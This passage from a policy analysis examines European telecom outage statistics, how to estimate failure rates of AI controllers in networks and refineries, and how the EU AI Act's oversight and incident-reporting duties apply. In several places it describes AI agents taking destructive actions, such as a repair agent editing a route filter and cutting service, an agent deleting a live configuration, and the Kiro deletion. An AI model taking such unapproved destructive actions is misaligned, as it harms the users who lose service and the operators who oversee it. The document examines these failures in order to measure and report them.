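The number of incidents rose by about a fifth from 2023 to 2024, while the user hours lost fell by more than half. The entire drop came from incidents involving a faulty software change or update, in which users lost 2,731 million hours in 2023 and 524 million in 2024. The hours lost in all other incidents rose slightly, from 1,175 million to 1,219 million. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks and the handling of outages may have improved, but their breakdown by technical cause supports a narrower explanation.

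A few very large outages could have produced the 2023 figure. Faulty changes accounted for about 15% of incidents that year, or roughly 23, with an average loss of almost 120 million user hours each. The statistics include messaging services such as WhatsApp as well as networks. If a service with 300 million users fails for two hours, that one incident adds 600 million user hours to the total. If one or two such failures occurred in 2023 and none in 2024, the drop would look like a great improvement in resilience.

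The increase in incidents is also hard to interpret because most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years. Lower thresholds would mainly add small incidents, and minor incidents did increase from 26 to 44. But very large incidents also increased, from 77 to 92, and lower thresholds are much less likely to explain that.

ENISA does not appear to have published an annual telecom report for 2025. CIRAS has figures for that year, but they cover digital infrastructure, a broader category that also includes services such as data centres. In that category, incidents fell from 409 in 2024 to 240 in 2025, and user hours lost fell by 95%, from 2,362 million to 127 million. ANCOM, Romania's telecom regulator, reported a much more modest improvement there, with more incidents in 2025 but nearly 27% fewer users affected by each on average. A change in reporting is more likely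 than a real improvement to explain most of the drop in the CIRAS figures, because the EU's general cyber security law, NIS2, replaced the telecom reporting rules on 18 October 2024 and countries have adopted it at different times.

CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a critique by Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team, warns that adding up incidents from different countries can be misleading. CIRAS combines reports that companies made under different laws, and countries may apply those laws very differently. A small country with low reporting thresholds could outweigh several large ones. Lendl also asked why malicious actions had suddenly overtaken malfunctions as a cause. In the June data, system failures outnumbered malicious actions by 753 to 466 in 2024, but malicious actions led by 941 to 447 in 2025. Attacks may have increased, but Lendl found in Austrian data that voluntary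 reports include a higher share of attacks than compulsory ones, so a change in who reports could also explain the shift.

ENISA seems to have acted on one of his complaints. In February the dashboard listed all incidents from before 2020 under "Other", and by June it listed them under digital infrastructure. Some errors remain. The 185 incidents for 2019 have a combined duration of about 12 million hours, an average of more than seven years each. If ENISA added a category for AI next year, the category's first few years of data would need the same scrutiny, because the count would rise from zero once companies began to use the label.

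### Why faulty software changes are a useful comparison

A faulty software change is the closest thing in ENISA's statistics to a bad action by an AI controller. In both cases, a legitimate instruction reaches working equipment through an authorised connection and does harm. The same safeguards apply to both, including testing, gradual rollout, limits enforced by the next network element, and automatic rollback.

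The figures show why those safeguards deserve the money. In 2024 there were 29 incidents with faulty changes, and they cost an average of 18 million user hours. The 41 incidents with cable cuts cost an average of 8 million. A digger usually cuts the cables in one place, while an operator can load bad software everywhere in one night. (Naydenov and colleagues give the total for faulty changes as 515 million user hours in their summary and 524 million in the body. The larger figure is probably right, since it equals the 183 million they list under system failures plus the 341 million under human errors.)

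Possibly none of these 29 incidents involved a learned model, since people and ordinary scripts make most software changes. The total number of AI failures could also exceed 29, because an operator could record an incident involving a model under almost any heading. Suppose a vendor's repair agent edits a route filter, an engineer approves the edit without reading it, and a region loses service. The operator could reasonably report a faulty software change, a software bug, a human error or a third-party failure. The 65 incidents involving third parties in 2024 could therefore include some in which a vendor's model played a part.

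A learned controller can also do harm without any software change. If a model drifts and gradually assigns too little capacity to a busy area, customers may have slow service for months while no single day's loss reaches the reporting threshold.

### Missing denominators and unreported near misses

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts or hours of operation as well as the number of failures. ENISA counts 29 harmful software changes but doesn't count the harmless ones. If European operators made a million changes in 2024, about one in 34,000 led to a reported incident; if they made 100,000, about one in 3,400 did. An operator therefore can't tell from ENISA's count whether an AI agent that fails once in 10,000 changes would be better or worse than its staff.

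Even when the denominator is known, failure rates are harder to compare if there are few events. Suppose 1,000 distillation columns under conventional control have 50 trips in a year, and 20 columns under AI control have two. The AI columns trip twice as often, at 0.10 trips per column per year instead of 0.05. But two events are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 0.36, so the AI's true trip rate could be several times lower than the conventional rate or seven times higher.

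Near misses are far more common than accidents and could fill the gap, but companies seldom publish them. US workplace safety rules require refineries to investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release and to keep the findings for five years, but not to send them to a public database. ENISA accepts reports of near misses, yet Naydenov and colleagues list only one among the telecom incidents of 2024. Across all the sectors in CIRAS, companies reported 857 significant incidents in 2025 and 89 near misses. Most near misses therefore went unreported, unless the networks' safeguards fail about ten times as often as they work.

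Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose 20 refineries install an optimiser and each has a 30% chance of a serious problem in the first year. About 14 will have no serious problem. If only those refineries agree to appear in the vendor's case studies, readers will see about 14 successes and no failures. If the risk were 5%, they would see almost the same thing, with about 19 successes and no failures. Case studies can prove that a controller can work, but readers can learn little from them about how often it fails, even when there are many.

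### Deciding whether the model was at fault

Most serious accidents have several causes, and an AI controller acts through other equipment that can also fail. In a hypothetical case, a column floods and trips while an optimiser is running it. The optimiser had raised the heat because a thermometer read 3°C too low, and the DCS had accepted the new setpoint because an engineer had widened its limits the week before. An operator saw the level rising and waited. The refinery could reasonably record this as an instrument fault, a configuration error, an operator error or an AI failure.

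Investigators can learn more by asking what would have happened with a different controller. They can feed the recorded measurements into the conventional fallback and see whether it would also have raised the heat. If it would have, the thermometer was the main problem. If the fallback would have kept the column stable, the optimiser contributed, even though its output was reasonable given the reading it received. This test requires records of the measurements, the model's version and output, and what the DCS did with that output. It also requires a simulator, because the recorded measurements no longer apply once the fallback's output differs from the optimiser's.

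Language models complicate the test because they can respond differently to identical input. A 3% chance of deleting a live configuration is a serious defect in an agent that makes thousands of repairs, but investigators might dismiss a deletion as a fluke if it recurred in only 3 of 100 repeats of the incident. They would need to repeat the case many times with the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then.

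Companies also have an interest in which cause is recorded. Amazon called the Kiro deletion a user error. If a reporting form allowed only one cause, that entry would have left out the fact that an AI agent chose the action. It would be better to record separately whether an AI system was active, what it did, and what caused the harm.

### How little four good years can prove

Even a perfect record from one site supports only a modest claim. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$ and independently of one another. The probability of seeing none in a period $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

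$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

ENEOS Materials reports four years without model-related problems, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.75 a year. At that rate, a controller would fail every 16 months on average but still have a one-in-twenty chance of running for four years without a failure.

| Rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one column |
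|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 26,000 | 3 |
| 0.00001 an hour | 300,000 | 34 |
| 0.000001 an hour | 3 million | 342 |

The middle row shows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (0.00001 an hour), the lowest rate that HSE lets a designer claim for a control system without a safety rating. Four years on one column are far too few to show that an AI controller reaches even this level, though they don't show that it falls short either, and most model-related problems would not be dangerous. If one failure occurs during the trial, the time needed to support this rate rises from 34 years to about 54.

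The calculation depends on several assumptions, and plants regularly break them. The failure rate has to stay constant, although drift can raise it and maintenance can lower it. The controller has to stay the same, so the record should arguably restart whenever the model is retrained. The company has to define a failure before the trial begins, and somebody has to notice and record every failure. Only hours when the AI was in control count. If it was in control for only 90% of the four years, the bound rises to 0.83 failures a year. Finally, the record provides little evidence about conditions that never occurred. For example, four years without a power cut provide no direct evidence of how the controller behaves in one.

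Combining records from many sites gives more operating hours. Imubit claims more than 100 closed-loop controllers, and 100 running for a year would accumulate 876,000 hours. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.0000034 an hour, which is below HSE's limit for an ordinary control system. The industry may therefore already have enough operating experience to support a useful claim, but it has not published the failures and hours needed to make one.

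A combined failure rate can hide a bad site. If 99 controllers never fail and one fails three times a year, the average is 0.03 failures per controller per year. Failures at different sites are also not independent if the sites all receive the same faulty update. Vendors should therefore publish operating hours and failures for each type of unit and each major version of the model.

Counting minor events could provide an answer much sooner. If the DCS blocks one of the AI's requests each week, four years produce about 208 blocked requests, enough to estimate the weekly rate to within about 14%. An operator could see within months whether a new model made more bad requests than the old one. But showing that blocked requests predict accidents is difficult. An increase might mean that the model has become more dangerous, or only that engineers have tightened the limits.

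### Which AI controllers the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act could improve the records because it requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain AI systems. Most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, these are AI safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

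This list covers telecom networks, because the Act's introductory text defines critical digital infrastructure by reference to another EU directive, which includes providers of public communications networks. The list does not include oil, so a refinery's AI controller does not become high-risk just because the refinery is important. It could still qualify if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. A neural network that controls when a pressure vessel trips might therefore qualify, but an optimiser that raises diesel output probably would not.

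How the Act adopted in 2024 treats an AI controller in a telecom network depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act includes any component that performs a safety function, and any whose failure endangers people or property. On a broad reading, an AI agent that can edit core routes would qualify, because its mistakes could stop emergency calls. The introductory text supports a narrower reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as fire alarm controls in a data centre. On that reading, an xApp that steers traffic probably wouldn't qualify.

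The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, since the Rogers and AT&T outages began in equipment that nobody would have called a safety component. But operators have good reason to prefer the narrow reading, and the examples in the text support it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendment, mentions clarifications to the Act's scope, so a company needs to check its classification against the amended text.

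### Oversight, fail-safe plans and later deadlines

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement covers switching off the AI but not shutting down the process it controls, which the crews at Texas City and Toledo had a greater need to do.

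The Act's language on fail-safe design is weaker. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and says companies may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. It does not require a verified fallback controller, a maximum time for switching to it or a test of the handover. A telecom operator could formally comply by having a backup that fails when the core network does. Standards and regulators would have to supply these details.

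The Act also requires automatic logs, which companies must normally keep for at least six months. These logs may improve the incident record more than the reporting duty does, because investigators can't replay a model's decision without knowing its inputs and actions. Six months is a short time for investigating drift, though, because the damage may become obvious only after the earliest logs are gone.

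None of these duties applies yet to AI in infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date. For AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

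Controllers installed before those dates may be exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers an existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. Whether an older controller ever has to meet the requirements could therefore depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, the rule may discourage operators from updating a drifting model, which would make the network less safe.

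### Reporting duties in the United States and the EU

Existing laws require accidents to be reported to authorities quickly, but the AI Act would allow more time to report whether an AI system helped cause them.

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC outage rules | Telecom operator | 2 hours | A fuller report within 3 days and a final one within 30 |
| CSB release rule | Owner or operator of the plant | 8 hours | CSB decides whether to investigate |
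| EU's NIS2 | Operator of the essential service | 24 hours | A notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later |
| EU's Seveso III Directive, on major industrial accidents | Operator of the site | As soon as practicable | The country enters the accident in eMARS within a year |
| EU AI Act, from the new dates | Usually the provider of the AI | 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | The provider investigates and corrects the system |

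NIS2 is a cyber security law that covers the computer systems of telecom networks and oil refineries, and the services that depend on those systems. An operator could report an outage or a plant shutdown under it without mentioning that a learned model was in control. The United States has no general federal duty to report that an AI controller was involved in a refinery accident or a network outage.

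The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many failures that would interest an engineer. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and, as quoted in the *Standardised schema* paper, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". AT&T restored its network within about 12 hours, so a similar outage caused by an AI agent might not count as irreversible, even if it cut off 125 million devices. It would still qualify as a serious incident if somebody died because an emergency call failed, but proving that link could take months.

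The provider's duty to report also begins only once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In a telecom network the provider is often a vendor, which may not learn of an outage until its customer calls. The customer must tell the vendor about a serious incident, but neither company gains from being the first to blame the model. The Act also exempts some providers from most of this reporting if they already have equivalent duties under another EU law. If regulators treat NIS2 as equivalent, an operator that builds its own AI might report the outage only under NIS2, whose reporting forms need not include a field for AI.

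Adding a few questions to the existing forms would avoid much of this trouble. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* recommends this general approach for India, which has no comprehensive AI law, and argues that strengthening telecom regulation is the most practical option. An outage form could ask whether a learned model was active, whether it was in advisory mode or closed loop, what it changed in the hour before the failure, and whether the fallback worked. The operator could answer without assigning blame.

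The main objection is that companies would disagree about what counts as AI. The risk-rating algorithm at Rogers might or might not qualify, and an operator that wanted to avoid reporting an AI failure could call a neural network "advanced analytics". A list of software functions would be harder to evade than a definition of AI. Regulators could ask on the form whether any software chose or approved a network change without a person, whatever method it used, and separately whether that software had learned from data. If operators also reported each year how many changes learned controllers and conventional automation had each made, regulators could compare the two.
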